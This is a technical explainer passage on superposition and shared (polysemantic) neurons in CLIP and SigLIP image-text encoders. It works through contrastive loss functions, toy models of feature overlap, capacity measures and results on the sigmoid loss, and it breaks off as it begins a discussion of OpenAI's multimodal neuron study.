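# Superposition and shared neurons in image-text encoders, and how training objectives affect them

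## Image-text encoders, neurons and superposition

An image-text encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turns a picture and a caption into vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the caption matches the picture and further apart when it does not. The encoder can then find photographs that match a phrase, or sort images into categories that a user types in. The best-known examples are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and SigLIP, which Google DeepMind released in 2023.

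Single units in image-text encoders often respond to several apparently unrelated things. One proposed explanation is superposition: a layer can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions if it places them along overlapping directions. CLIP and SigLIP are trained with different loss functions, which raises the question of whether the loss affects how much the properties overlap. Answering this question requires distinguishing superposition from units that respond to several properties, because such units can occur without superposition.

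### How CLIP and SigLIP learn

CLIP's training data were 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on batches of 32,768 pairs at a time. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of an image with a caption, and only N of them are real, so each CLIP batch holds more than a billion false combinations. Each network's output passes through a linear map and is then scaled to length 1. Write $x_i$ for the resulting vector of image i and $y_j$ for that of caption j. Their dot product $x_i \cdot y_j$ is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. CLIP minimises the softmax contrastive loss:

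$$L_{\text{softmax}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first logarithm measures how well the model matches image i to its own caption out of all N captions. The second measures how well it matches caption i to its own image out of all N images. The multiplier t, which is also learned during training, sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these scores. Radford and colleagues started it at 1/0.07, about 14, and capped it at 100.

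SigLIP replaces the multiple-choice test with a yes-or-no question about every combination separately. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, define the sigmoid contrastive loss as

$$L_{\text{sigmoid}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for a false one. The bias b is a second learned number. False pairs outnumber real ones by N−1 to 1, so Zhai and colleagues start with t = 10 and b = −10, which makes the untrained model rate nearly every combination a mismatch. (The formula printed in their paper gives b the opposite sign. The version here follows their pseudocode, and it is the one under which a starting value of −10 makes sense.)

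To illustrate the difference, suppose a batch contains images of a dog on a beach, a dog in the snow and a red bus, each with a matching caption, and that t = 10 and b = −6. Each cell below gives an invented similarity, followed by the sigmoid loss's penalty for that image and caption.

| Image | "a dog on a beach" | "a dog in the snow" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | 0.8 → 0.13 | 0.6 → 0.69 | 0.0 → 0.002 |
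| Dog in the snow | 0.5 → 0.31 | 0.7 → 0.31 | 0.0 → 0.002 |
| Red bus | 0.0 → 0.002 | 0.0 → 0.002 | 0.9 → 0.05 |

The nine penalties add up to 1.51, and dividing by three gives a sigmoid loss of 0.50. The largest penalty is for the beach photograph with the snow caption, where 10 × 0.6 − 6 = 0, so the model assigns a probability of 0.5 that the two belong together. Under the softmax loss, the model chooses a caption for the beach photograph using weights $e^8$, $e^6$ and $e^0$. The right caption gets probability 0.88, for a penalty of 0.13. The choice between the two dog photographs for the snow caption is less certain, with probability 0.73 for the right one and a penalty of 0.31. Averaged over all six choices, the softmax loss is 0.10. The two losses add up different things, so comparing their sizes doesn't show which one the model satisfies better.

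The two losses respond differently to changes in the batch and in the similarities. Removing the snow pair from the batch cuts the beach photograph's softmax penalty from 0.13 to 0.0003, because that pair was its only serious competitor, while its sigmoid penalty with its own caption stays at 0.13. Lowering all nine similarities by 0.1 leaves the softmax loss unchanged, because it depends only on differences within a row or column, but raises the sigmoid loss to 0.53, because that loss measures each similarity against a fixed threshold. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (Bordes, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same contrast through the losses' history. SigLIP returns to an older binary method called noise contrastive estimation, from which CLIP's multi-class loss descends.

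Both losses treat every other caption in the batch as wrong. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption noisy and imperfect. It fails for the two dogs, since "a dog" is true of both photographs. The two losses end up with similar accuracy. When Zhai and colleagues trained both on the same English web data, SigLIP was more accurate at batch sizes below about 32,000, and the gap shrank as the batches grew. We can't tell from similar accuracy whether the two losses organise the inside of the network in the same way.

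### Inside the image encoder

The image network is usually a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). It cuts the image into square patches. A 224 × 224 pixel image with patches 16 pixels wide gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the "Base" size, and the network adds a second vector to it that encodes the patch's position in the image. The original design also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. It corresponds to no patch and collects information about the whole image.

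These 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size and 24 in the Large. Each layer applies two blocks in turn:

$$z' = z + \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z)), \qquad z'' = z' + \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'))$$

LN is a normalisation step. Attention moves information between positions in the image, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream.

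The MLP first expands the vector, from 768 numbers to 3,072 in the Base size and from 1,024 to 4,096 in the Large. It then applies a nonlinear function, GELU, to each of the expanded numbers and maps the result back to the original width. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The neurons are the expanded numbers after GELU. A Base encoder therefore has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 neurons, and a Large one has 98,304. Each neuron takes a separate value at each of the 197 positions in an image, so reporting "the activation" of a neuron requires choosing one position or combining the values from all positions, for instance by taking their maximum or average.

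After the last layer, the encoder has to reduce its many vectors to one. CLIP keeps the class token and discards the rest. SigLIP, which has no such token, uses a learned query vector to take a weighted mixture of the patch outputs, and a small network then processes the mixture (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, *No Hard Negatives Required*, 2026). After pooling, CLIP applies a linear map that makes image and text comparable. In the ViT-L/14 version, a Large transformer with 14-pixel patches, this map takes 1,024 numbers to 768, and *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (2026) warns that it may discard visual information that plays no part in matching captions. A published CLIP and a published SigLIP therefore differ in pooling as well as loss, apart from any differences in training data.

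Why give the name "neuron" to the MLP's coordinates and withhold it from the others? Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, answer with the idea of a privileged basis. Take a vector that only linear maps read from and write to, apply any invertible linear transformation to it, and undo the transformation in the weights that come next. The network computes exactly what it did before, though every coordinate now means something else. The coordinate axes of such a vector are arbitrary, and Elhage and colleagues place the residual stream in this class. CLIP's final embedding is similar: rotate all image and text vectors by the same rotation, and every cosine similarity stays as it was. The MLP's hidden layer is different because GELU acts on each coordinate separately, and a rotation before it would change the result. Its axes are therefore special, and it makes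 sense to ask what a single one responds to. Studies of CLIP such as *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) and *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) accordingly look for their neurons in the MLP layers. (CLIP also exists in convolutional versions, where the counterpart of a neuron is a channel.)

### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "red" or "dog". The word is hard to define more precisely. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They use the last, though they admit it is slightly circular.

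The usual model of how a layer holds its features is additive. Each feature i has a direction $w_i$ in the space of activations and, on a given image, a value $f_i$ that is zero when the feature is absent. The layer's activation vector is the sum

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_d w_d$$

with d features in m dimensions. One coordinate of h is one neuron, so neuron k receives $f_i$ multiplied by the k-th entry of $w_i$, summed over all features. A polysemantic neuron is one where several unrelated features have sizeable entries. To read feature i back, the simplest method is to take the dot product of h with $w_i$:

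$$w_i \cdot h = f_i\,|w_i|^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} f_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)$$

The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from other active features whose directions overlap with $w_i$. The sum is zero if all directions are perpendicular, but a space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If a layer represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap.

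The overlaps can be small. The Welch bound (1974) states that among d unit vectors in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an inner product of absolute value $\sqrt{(d-m)/(m(d-1))}$ or more. A Base-sized MLP has 3,072 neurons, and for ten times as many features (30,720), the bound is only about 0.017. Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active together, so this kind of storage works best when each feature is rarely active.

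Interference need not be harmful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes the standard case, in which features are sparse and weakly correlated and interference behaves like noise, from one in which features tend to occur together. If "beach" and "sea" usually appear in the same images, a positive overlap between their directions means that the presence of one raises the reading for the other, which is usually correct.

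### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest geometrical example has three features and two neurons. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, let the features stand for red, green and blue and point them 120 degrees apart:

$$w_{\text{red}} = (1,\,0), \quad w_{\text{green}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_{\text{blue}} = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

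Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, whose magnitude equals the Welch bound for three directions in a plane. If only green is active, with value 1, the activation vector is $w_{\text{green}}$, and its dot products with the red, green and blue directions are −1/2, 1 and −1/2. The red and blue values should be 0, and because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to 0, which gives the correct result of 0, 1, 0. The same holds when any one feature is active alone, at any strength, so two numbers can represent the three features without error in these cases.

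With two features active, the method starts to fail. Red and green together, each at value 1, give dot products of 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU readout identifies the right two features but halves their values. A decoder designed for at most two active features can still recover them exactly. With three active features, no decoder can succeed in general. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red, with red alone at 1/3, produces the same activation vector as a salmon with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each. Equal amounts of all three colours cancel to zero, which is the same vector as when all three are absent.

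How much of the space does each feature occupy? Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

$$C_i = \frac{|w_i|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has capacity 1, a whole dimension to itself, and overlap lowers the figure. In the triangle each feature has $C_i = 1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = 2/3$, and the three together come to 2, the number of dimensions available. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed that number. Two features that point in opposite directions along one line have capacity 1/2 each, and five arranged as a pentagon in a plane have 2/5. Capacity also has a reading in terms of decoding. For independent features of equal variance it is the squared correlation between a feature's true value and its plain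 dot-product reading, so without the ReLU that reading accounts for at most two thirds of each colour's variance.

### Shared neurons without superposition

Now take two features in two dimensions, with the first along (1, 0) and the second along (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature. Rotate both directions by 45 degrees and they become

$$w_1 = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2},\,\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

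Both neurons now respond to both features, the first to their difference and the second to their sum, so both are polysemantic. But the two feature directions are orthogonal, since their inner product is −1/2 + 1/2 = 0, and a dot product can therefore read each feature without interference. Both capacities are still 1 because rotation does not change capacity. Scherlis and colleagues compare this case with overlapping directions to show that both produce polysemantic neurons.

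The rotated example needs neurons that can go negative, which they cannot do after a ReLU. (GELU allows only slightly negative values.) If two features both increase the same neuron's activation, and neither pushes any neuron below zero, their directions must overlap. But features can overlap in this way even when the layer has no more features than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two features with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first neuron then equals $2f_1 + f_2$ and the second equals $f_1 + 2f_2$, so both neurons respond to both features. Twice the first neuron minus the second is $3f_1$, and twice the second minus the first is $3f_2$, so a linear decoder can recover both features perfectly, whatever their values.

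If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must serve more than one feature. Shared neurons alone, however, do not prove superposition. A catalogue of neurons labelled "dogs and buses" shows that features share neurons, but not how the feature directions are arranged in the layer.

### Superposition as overlap plus recovery

A usable definition has to look at the directions and at whether anything can read the features back. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and practice of the subject, take theirs from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions. First, every feature in the set has a nonzero inner product with at least one other. Second, a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to within a chosen tolerance ε, in the sense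 that

$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error in reading } f_i}{\text{variance of } f_i} \;\geq\; 1-\varepsilon$$

The first condition rules out the rotated pair. The second rules out directions so crowded that the layer has in effect lost the features.

The pair (2, 1) and (1, 2) meets both conditions with only two features in two dimensions, so the definition is broader than the everyday description of superposition as more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two using the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by the number of dimensions m. The pair scores 2/2 = 1. Only a value above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions.

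The packing degree depends on the decoder, as the three colours show. Suppose that each colour appears independently in 5% of images, always with value 1, and that the tolerance is 0.05. The ReLU readout errs only when colours appear together, and its $R^2$ is about 0.97 for each colour, so all three features count and the packing degree is 3/2. The best linear decoder for the same activations reaches an $R^2$ of only 2/3, however rare the colours are, so no feature counts and the packing degree is 0. A linear probe (a linear readout fitted to labelled examples) can therefore do poorly on a feature that a nonlinear readout recovers accurately from the same layer.

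In these examples, the directions are known because someone specified them. Nobody knows the full list of features or their directions in CLIP or SigLIP, so researchers have to estimate both from activations. They often use sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct each activation vector from a few units out of a large set. The estimate also depends on the images used to produce the activations, since they determine how often features occur and which ones occur together. A claim that one encoder has more superposition than another is therefore incomplete without the features, images, decoder and tolerance used.

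## What theory says about training objectives and shared neurons

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap. Whether training produces this overlap depends on the loss and on how often each feature occurs in the data. The most complete results come from models small enough to inspect in full, but those models were not trained on images or captions, or with a contrastive loss. Theorems about the losses of CLIP and SigLIP describe the final embeddings, not the neurons, and it is difficult to connect them to the small-model results.

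### When a toy model shares dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress d feature values into m numbers, with m less than d, and then to rebuild them. The network computes $h = Wf$, where the columns of W are the feature directions, and its output is

$$\hat f = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared error in each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenter assigns. The inputs are artificial. In the usual setup, described by Ivanitskiy and colleagues, each feature is active with some probability p, independently of the others, and takes a uniformly random value when active.

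Elhage and colleagues varied how important the features were and how often they were active. According to a survey by Shi and colleagues, the trained networks represented some features in their own dimensions, placed others along shared directions and dropped the rest. The outcome reflects a trade-off between losing a feature and the interference from keeping it.

Two on/off features in a single dimension show where the trade tips. Let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I, and leave out the biases. A network that keeps only the first feature makes an error of 1 whenever the second is present, for an average cost of $Ip$. The alternative is to point the two features in opposite directions, so that $h = f_1 - f_2$. The ReLU readout is then correct unless both are present, when h = 0 and both seem absent, for an average cost of $(1+I)p^2$. Sharing is cheaper when

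$$p < \frac{I}{1+I}$$

If the two features are equally important, sharing a neuron is better than dedicating it to one of them whenever each is present in fewer than half the inputs. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better only when each is present in fewer than 1/11 of the inputs, or about 9%.

This comparison covers two hand-picked arrangements, and training can find others. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath examined the same case in a model without biases. He found that two important, frequently active features can end up pointing in the same direction, with both weights near 0.71, even when they are uncorrelated.

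Scherlis and colleagues studied a related model with a quadratic objective and obtained a different threshold, which depends on kurtosis. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is $E[f^4]/E[f^2]^2$, and it is high when the feature is usually near its average but occasionally far from it. Features of middling importance receive a fraction of a dimension when kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution, while below 3 each feature gets a whole dimension or none. An on/off feature that is on with probability p, shifted to have mean zero, has kurtosis $1/(p(1-p)) - 3$, which exceeds 3 when p is below about 0.21. Rarity favours sharing in both models, but the threshold frequencies differ, so neither number applies to CLIP.

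Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Spectral Superposition* that once a toy model has used all its capacity, its features fall into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. Features interfere only with others in their group. The paper illustrates this with five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The capacities, 2/3 for each hand sign and 1/2 for each side of the coin, add up to the three available dimensions.

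Replacing $W$ with $RW$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix, rotates all the feature directions together. Since $(RW)^\top(RW) = W^\top W$, the output stays the same for every input, and so does the loss. A toy model of this kind can predict how much two features overlap but not which neurons they share, because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity to distinguish one set of axes from another.

### The role of the training data

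The assumption that features are independent is the least realistic part of the set-up. Suppose that 10,000 images include 150 with a horse and 100 with a saddle, including 90 with both. A toaster appears in another 100 images, one of which also contains a horse. One dimension has to hold "horse" and one other feature, with equal importance and no biases. The table gives the total squared error for three arrangements. In the last column both weights are $1/\sqrt2$, so each reading is the average of the two feature values.

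| Features | Drop the rarer one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse and saddle | 100 | 180 | 35 |
| Horse and toaster | 100 | 2 | 124 |

The saddle is best placed along the horse's direction and the toaster opposite to it. Both rows use the same network and loss, so the difference comes entirely from the counts. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* found related effects in trained toy models, where correlated features formed clusters and cycles when the layer was narrow or training penalised large weights.

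A training set of images and captions fixes these counts for an image-text encoder. It also affects the counterpart of importance, which nobody assigns by hand. A feature lowers a contrastive loss only if it helps separate the right caption from the others. "Snow" helps when the batch contains two photographs of dogs and only one shows snow. Lens blur may be common in photographs, but it contributes little if captions seldom mention it. By this analogy, two datasets with the same images and different captions could lead to different overlaps.

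The number of features present at once matters too. For on/off features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a ReLU readout can identify exactly which ones are active, provided their directions are suitably spread out. With $m$ neurons and $d$ features, this works for on the order of $m/\log d$ active features if they are a random selection, but only about $\sqrt m$ if the guarantee must hold for every possible selection. For 3,072 neurons and 30,720 features, these are roughly 300 and 55. Both expressions leave out constant factors, so they are not limits for a real encoder. The contents of a photograph are far from a random selection, so the larger figure may be too optimistic for a street scene or a kitchen.

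### Shared neurons with capacity to spare

Neurons can also end up shared when there is no shortage of them. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied small models with at least as many neurons as features. Each feature could have had a direction perpendicular to all the others. At random initialisation, however, several features can start out closest to the same neuron. Noise or a penalty that favours sparse activity then strengthens each feature's link to its leading neuron, and the features stay together. The name for this is incidental polysemanticity. (Ivanov and colleagues use "incidental" for something else, the packing together of features that rarely co-occur.)

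Collisions of this kind are common even in wide layers. If d features each settle on one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs on the same neuron is

$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2m}$$

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would be expected to share a neuron by chance, even though giving every feature its own neuron would leave 900 unused. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models, but they did not show that it accounts for the polysemantic neurons in CLIP.

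### What a contrastive loss leaves free

The training loss in toy models rewards recovering each feature separately. The CLIP and SigLIP losses do not, and they depend on the embeddings only through the inner products $x_i \cdot y_j$ between image and caption vectors. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) expresses both losses as functions of these inner products, a multiplier t and, for the sigmoid loss, a bias b.

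Rotating all image and caption vectors by the same matrix R preserves their similarities, because a rotation satisfies $R^\top R = I$:

$$(Rx_i)\cdot(Ry_j) = x_i^\top R^\top R\, y_j = x_i\cdot y_j$$

Applying the same rotation R to CLIP's image and text embeddings leaves the loss unchanged for any batch. This rotation requires no change to the architecture, because both networks end in a linear map and R can be multiplied into each. Every trained CLIP model therefore has infinitely many counterparts with the same loss and search results but different coordinates. This means the loss can't explain why a particular coordinate of an embedding responds only to dogs, for example.

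Without the scaling to length 1, even more transformations would preserve every inner product. For any invertible matrix A, one could multiply the image vectors by A and the caption vectors by the transpose of $A^{-1}$. This can stretch some directions and shrink others, which changes the angles between image features. Fixing the lengths generally rules this out and leaves rotations.

Plain gradient descent doesn't remove the remaining freedom to rotate the embedding. If two runs start from final maps that differ by a rotation R and see the same batches, their gradients and their maps after each step also differ by R. When the starting weights are independent draws from a single normal distribution with mean zero, every rotation of a starting point is equally likely, so no set of embedding axes has an advantage at any stage of training.

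The loss does exert a definite pull on each image vector. Before the correction for unit length, one step of gradient descent moves $x_i$ along

$$a_{ii}\,y_i - \sum_{j\neq i} a_{ij}\,y_j$$

with positive weights a that depend on the loss. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) derives a similar expression for CLIP and concludes that the loss constrains the image encoder only within the space spanned by the caption vectors. The restriction may have little force in the strict sense, since thousands of captions can easily span a space of 768 dimensions. It does make clear that the push on an image always comes from captions.

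CLIP's softmax loss and SigLIP's sigmoid loss weight these pushes and pulls differently. In the earlier example with photographs of a dog on a beach, a dog in the snow and a red bus, with t = 10 and b = −6, the sigmoid loss pushes the beach photograph away from the snow caption with a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.19 for the softmax loss. The pull towards its own caption has a weight of 0.12 under the sigmoid loss and 0.08 under the softmax loss. These values depend on t and b, which change during training. Such differences could alter the importance of a feature such as "snow", and therefore the amount of sharing, but no theorem connects the loss to the amount of sharing.

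### What can favour particular axes

The loss doesn't distinguish one axis from another, but the nonlinearity inside the MLP does. With a ReLU, used here for simplicity, two neurons with inputs (1, −1) output (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0). The ReLU leaves these values unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1), and the later layers would receive a different vector. In general, we can relabel the neurons of an MLP without changing what it computes, but we can't rotate them freely.

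Adam, a widely used optimiser, can also favour some embedding axes over others, although the loss does not. It divides the gradient of each weight by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so on the first step only the sign remains. A gradient of (3, 1) produces a step in the direction (1, 1). Rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (1.41, 2.83), which also produces a step in the direction (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0). The direction of the step therefore depends on the choice of axes, which never happens in plain gradient descent. This shows that an effect is possible, but not how large it is in CLIP or SigLIP.

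Scaling a vector to length 1 treats all directions alike, but the normalisation inside a transformer does not. It subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), and usually multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. A linear map that follows can absorb those factors, so they matter more for how training proceeds than for what the network can compute.

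Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, can fix the distances between representations without fixing their axes. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied linear autoencoders, which compress their input with one matrix and rebuild it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible map V applied to the compressed vector. Without weight decay, V depends on the initial weights, and in their experiment none of 48 pairs of runs had matching distances between inputs, whatever the number of training examples. With weight decay, the distances matched reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Weight decay fixes the product $V^\top V$, which determines the distances. A rotation after V leaves this product unchanged, so two runs can have the same distances but unrelated coordinates.

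### Zero-loss solutions of the sigmoid loss

The rotation argument shows that some embeddings are equally good. Bangachev and colleagues also characterised all the embeddings that can bring the sigmoid loss to zero. Earlier proofs covered cases with no more pairs than dimensions, or with an unlimited number of pairs in a fixed number of dimensions. SigLIP 2, a later version of SigLIP, lies between these cases, with about 10 billion pairs in roughly 1,000 dimensions.

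Their condition involves two numbers, a margin γ of at least zero and a relative bias β:

$$x_i\cdot y_i \geq \beta+\gamma \quad\text{for every } i, \qquad x_i\cdot y_j \leq \beta-\gamma \quad\text{for every } i\neq j$$

This condition means that a single threshold β separates all real pairs from all false ones, with a gap of at least 2γ between them. If b = −βt, the model gives a pair exactly at the threshold equal odds of being real or false. Every penalty is then at most $\log(1+e^{-t\gamma})$, which tends to zero as t grows if γ > 0. Conversely, any sequence of embeddings whose loss tends to zero has a limit that meets the condition, possibly with γ = 0.

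The three photographs already satisfy it. The lowest similarity of a real pair is 0.7 and the highest of a false pair is 0.6, so β = 0.65 and γ = 0.05. With t = 10 and b = −6 the loss was 0.50. With t = 200 and b = −130 it is 0.00003, although the similarities are unchanged. When t and b are learnable, training can use the bias b to put the threshold in the gap and the multiplier t to magnify the gap, so the encoder only has to produce some gap. If both were fixed in advance, the loss would continue to reward particular similarities.

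The softmax loss allows each image its own threshold (and each caption too, in CLIP's two-way version). If the similarity between the bus and its caption drops from 0.9 to 0.3, the softmax loss can still approach zero, because the bus and its caption are still more similar to each other than to anything else. The sigmoid loss can't, because it needs one threshold for all pairs, and no threshold is both below 0.3 and above 0.6, the similarity between the beach photograph and the snow caption. SigLIP's condition is therefore stricter, and every embedding that meets it with a positive gap also meets CLIP's.

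How many pairs fit? Bangachev and colleagues prove that the maximum grows exponentially with the number of dimensions m, provided that β + γ < 1 and 3γ < 1 + β. Write

$$\alpha = \frac{1+\beta-3\gamma}{1+\beta+\gamma}$$

When m is large, each added dimension multiplies the maximum by a factor between $(1-\alpha^2)^{-1/2}$ and $(1-\alpha)^{-1/2}$. For β = 0 and γ = 0.1, α is 0.64 and the factor lies between 1.30 and 1.66. If we ignore terms that grow more slowly than m, even the lower factor allows 10 billion pairs in about 90 dimensions.

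Published SigLIP models come close to the condition without meeting it. Bangachev and colleagues measured eight of them on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After discarding the worst 5% of real pairs and of false pairs, they found margins between 0.010 and 0.014. Wider embeddings tended to have larger margins, but they also belong to larger networks, so eight models can't separate the two influences. In a SigLIP 2 model of Base size the learned values are t ≈ 117.8 and b ≈ −12.9, which puts the threshold at 0.11. (Bangachev and colleagues print −0.11. Their formula subtracts the bias, whereas SigLIP adds it, as *BiCLIP* (2026) also writes it.)

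Another theorem in the same paper concerns the modality gap, the tendency of image vectors and caption vectors to occupy separate regions. If every real pair has positive similarity and every false pair has negative similarity, some plane through the origin separates all the images from all but at most m of the captions. All eight models showed complete separation, but more than 5% of their false pairs have positive similarity. They therefore don't exactly meet the theorem's condition, and the theorem only suggests an explanation for the separation.

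These results describe how image-caption pairs pack on a sphere, not how features fit into neurons. The proofs assume that encoders can put any image or caption anywhere, which allows solutions with no features at all. For example, the encoders could give each image a different random unit vector and give its caption the same vector. This satisfies the condition, because real pairs have similarity 1 and false pairs have less. But two dogs would be no closer on average than a dog and a bus, and no direction would stand for "dog". Whatever makes real encoders organise images by content must come from the architecture, the data and the course of training. Likewise, the room for 10 billion pairs in 90 dimensions can't be used to estimate how many features a layer can hold.

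### Whether the two losses have the same limit

Real encoders can't memorise an endless supply of pairs, so it is useful to ask what each loss would favour with unlimited data. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026) identifies the relevant quantity as the log-density ratio, which for two kinds of data is the pointwise mutual information:

$$r(\text{image},\text{caption}) = \log\frac{p(\text{image},\text{caption})}{p(\text{image})\,p(\text{caption})}$$

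The value r is zero when the image and caption occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive when they occur together more often. A caption that is 100 times as likely beside a given picture as elsewhere has r = log 100, or 4.6.

For a model that can assign any score to any pair, the softmax loss is lowest when $t\,x\cdot y$ equals r plus an arbitrary constant, which cancels in every comparison. The sigmoid loss is lowest when $t\,x\cdot y + b$ equals $r - \log(N-1)$, because false pairs outnumber real ones by N−1 to 1. For a batch of 32,768, $-\log(N-1)$ is −10.4, close to the −10 at which Zhai and colleagues start the bias. So the two losses favour the same relation between images and captions and differ only in a constant.

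Actual embeddings can't reproduce r exactly, because their similarities lie between −1 and 1 and they have only a few hundred dimensions to capture all the associations in the data. The losses weigh the resulting errors differently, as in the snow caption example. Shi, Han and colleagues offer a conjecture about the limits of the CLIP and SigLIP losses, but it hasn't been proved.

They do prove a result about another pair of contrastive losses, in an idealised model with a finite set of inputs. The pair is InfoNCE, the family that includes CLIP's loss, and the spectral contrastive loss, which uses squared similarities. As the amount of data grows, the distances between inputs learned under the two losses come to have the same order, but one set of distances is a curved, increasing function of the other. Lowering the temperature of InfoNCE, which corresponds to raising t, only rescales the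 distances.

The experiments confirmed the theorem within that model. None of 96 pairs of runs agreed exactly on the order of all distances among eight inputs when trained on up to 268 million examples, but 94 of 96 did with 17 billion. But when Shi, Han and colleagues trained neural networks with both losses on 500,000 images from the CIFAR-5m dataset, all 64 pairs of runs disagreed even about which images are nearest neighbours. Fitting an increasing function between the two sets of distances removed a median of only 15% of the discrepancy left by a straight-line fit. A shared ideal limit is therefore weak evidence that two trained networks will resemble each other, even in their embeddings.

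### Predictions that experiments can test

The cleanest test is to compare the coordinates of a CLIP embedding before and after a random rotation. If only the loss mattered, the original coordinates should be no easier to interpret than the rotated ones. If they are easier, this would suggest that the optimiser, or some other part of training that treats coordinates separately, also matters. In the hidden layers of the MLP, the original neurons could well be easier to interpret whatever the optimiser.

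Varying a layer's width should help distinguish the two causes of shared neurons. Sharing forced by a shortage of neurons ends once the layer has one for every feature. Incidental sharing continues past that width, with about half as many colliding pairs each time the width doubles. These pairs should also differ between runs with different random seeds, since they depend on the initial weights.

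The toy models predict that co-occurrence affects overlap even when the loss stays the same. To test this, an experimenter could train one encoder on data in which saddles usually appear on horses and another on data in which saddles usually appear alone, keeping the overall frequencies of horses and saddles the same in both. The directions for "horse" and "saddle" should overlap more in the first encoder.

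Theory doesn't predict whether CLIP's loss or SigLIP's leads to more neuron sharing. The calculation with unlimited data implies that encoders trained on the same pairs should rank captions and images similarly. Their hidden neurons could still differ, either because the two losses weight competing captions differently or by chance. Comparing the losses therefore requires a baseline from two runs with the same loss and different seeds, since a difference between losses means little unless it exceeds the difference between seeds.

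## Evidence from reading individual neurons

The most direct way to study a neuron is to collect the images that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. If the images show unrelated things, the neuron may be polysemantic. Researchers have studied CLIP's neurons this way since 2021 and have often found that a single neuron responds to several things. How much we can learn about superposition from this work depends on which units the researchers counted as neurons and who decided that two things were unrelated.

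### The Spider-Man neuron

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, an early study published in 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI examined RN50x4, a convolutional version of CLIP built on the image network ResNet-50 and scaled up fourfold. They used feature visualisation, which changes the pixels of an image step by step, following the gradient, until a chosen neuron responds as strongly as possible. They also searched a collection of existing images for those that activated the neuron most.

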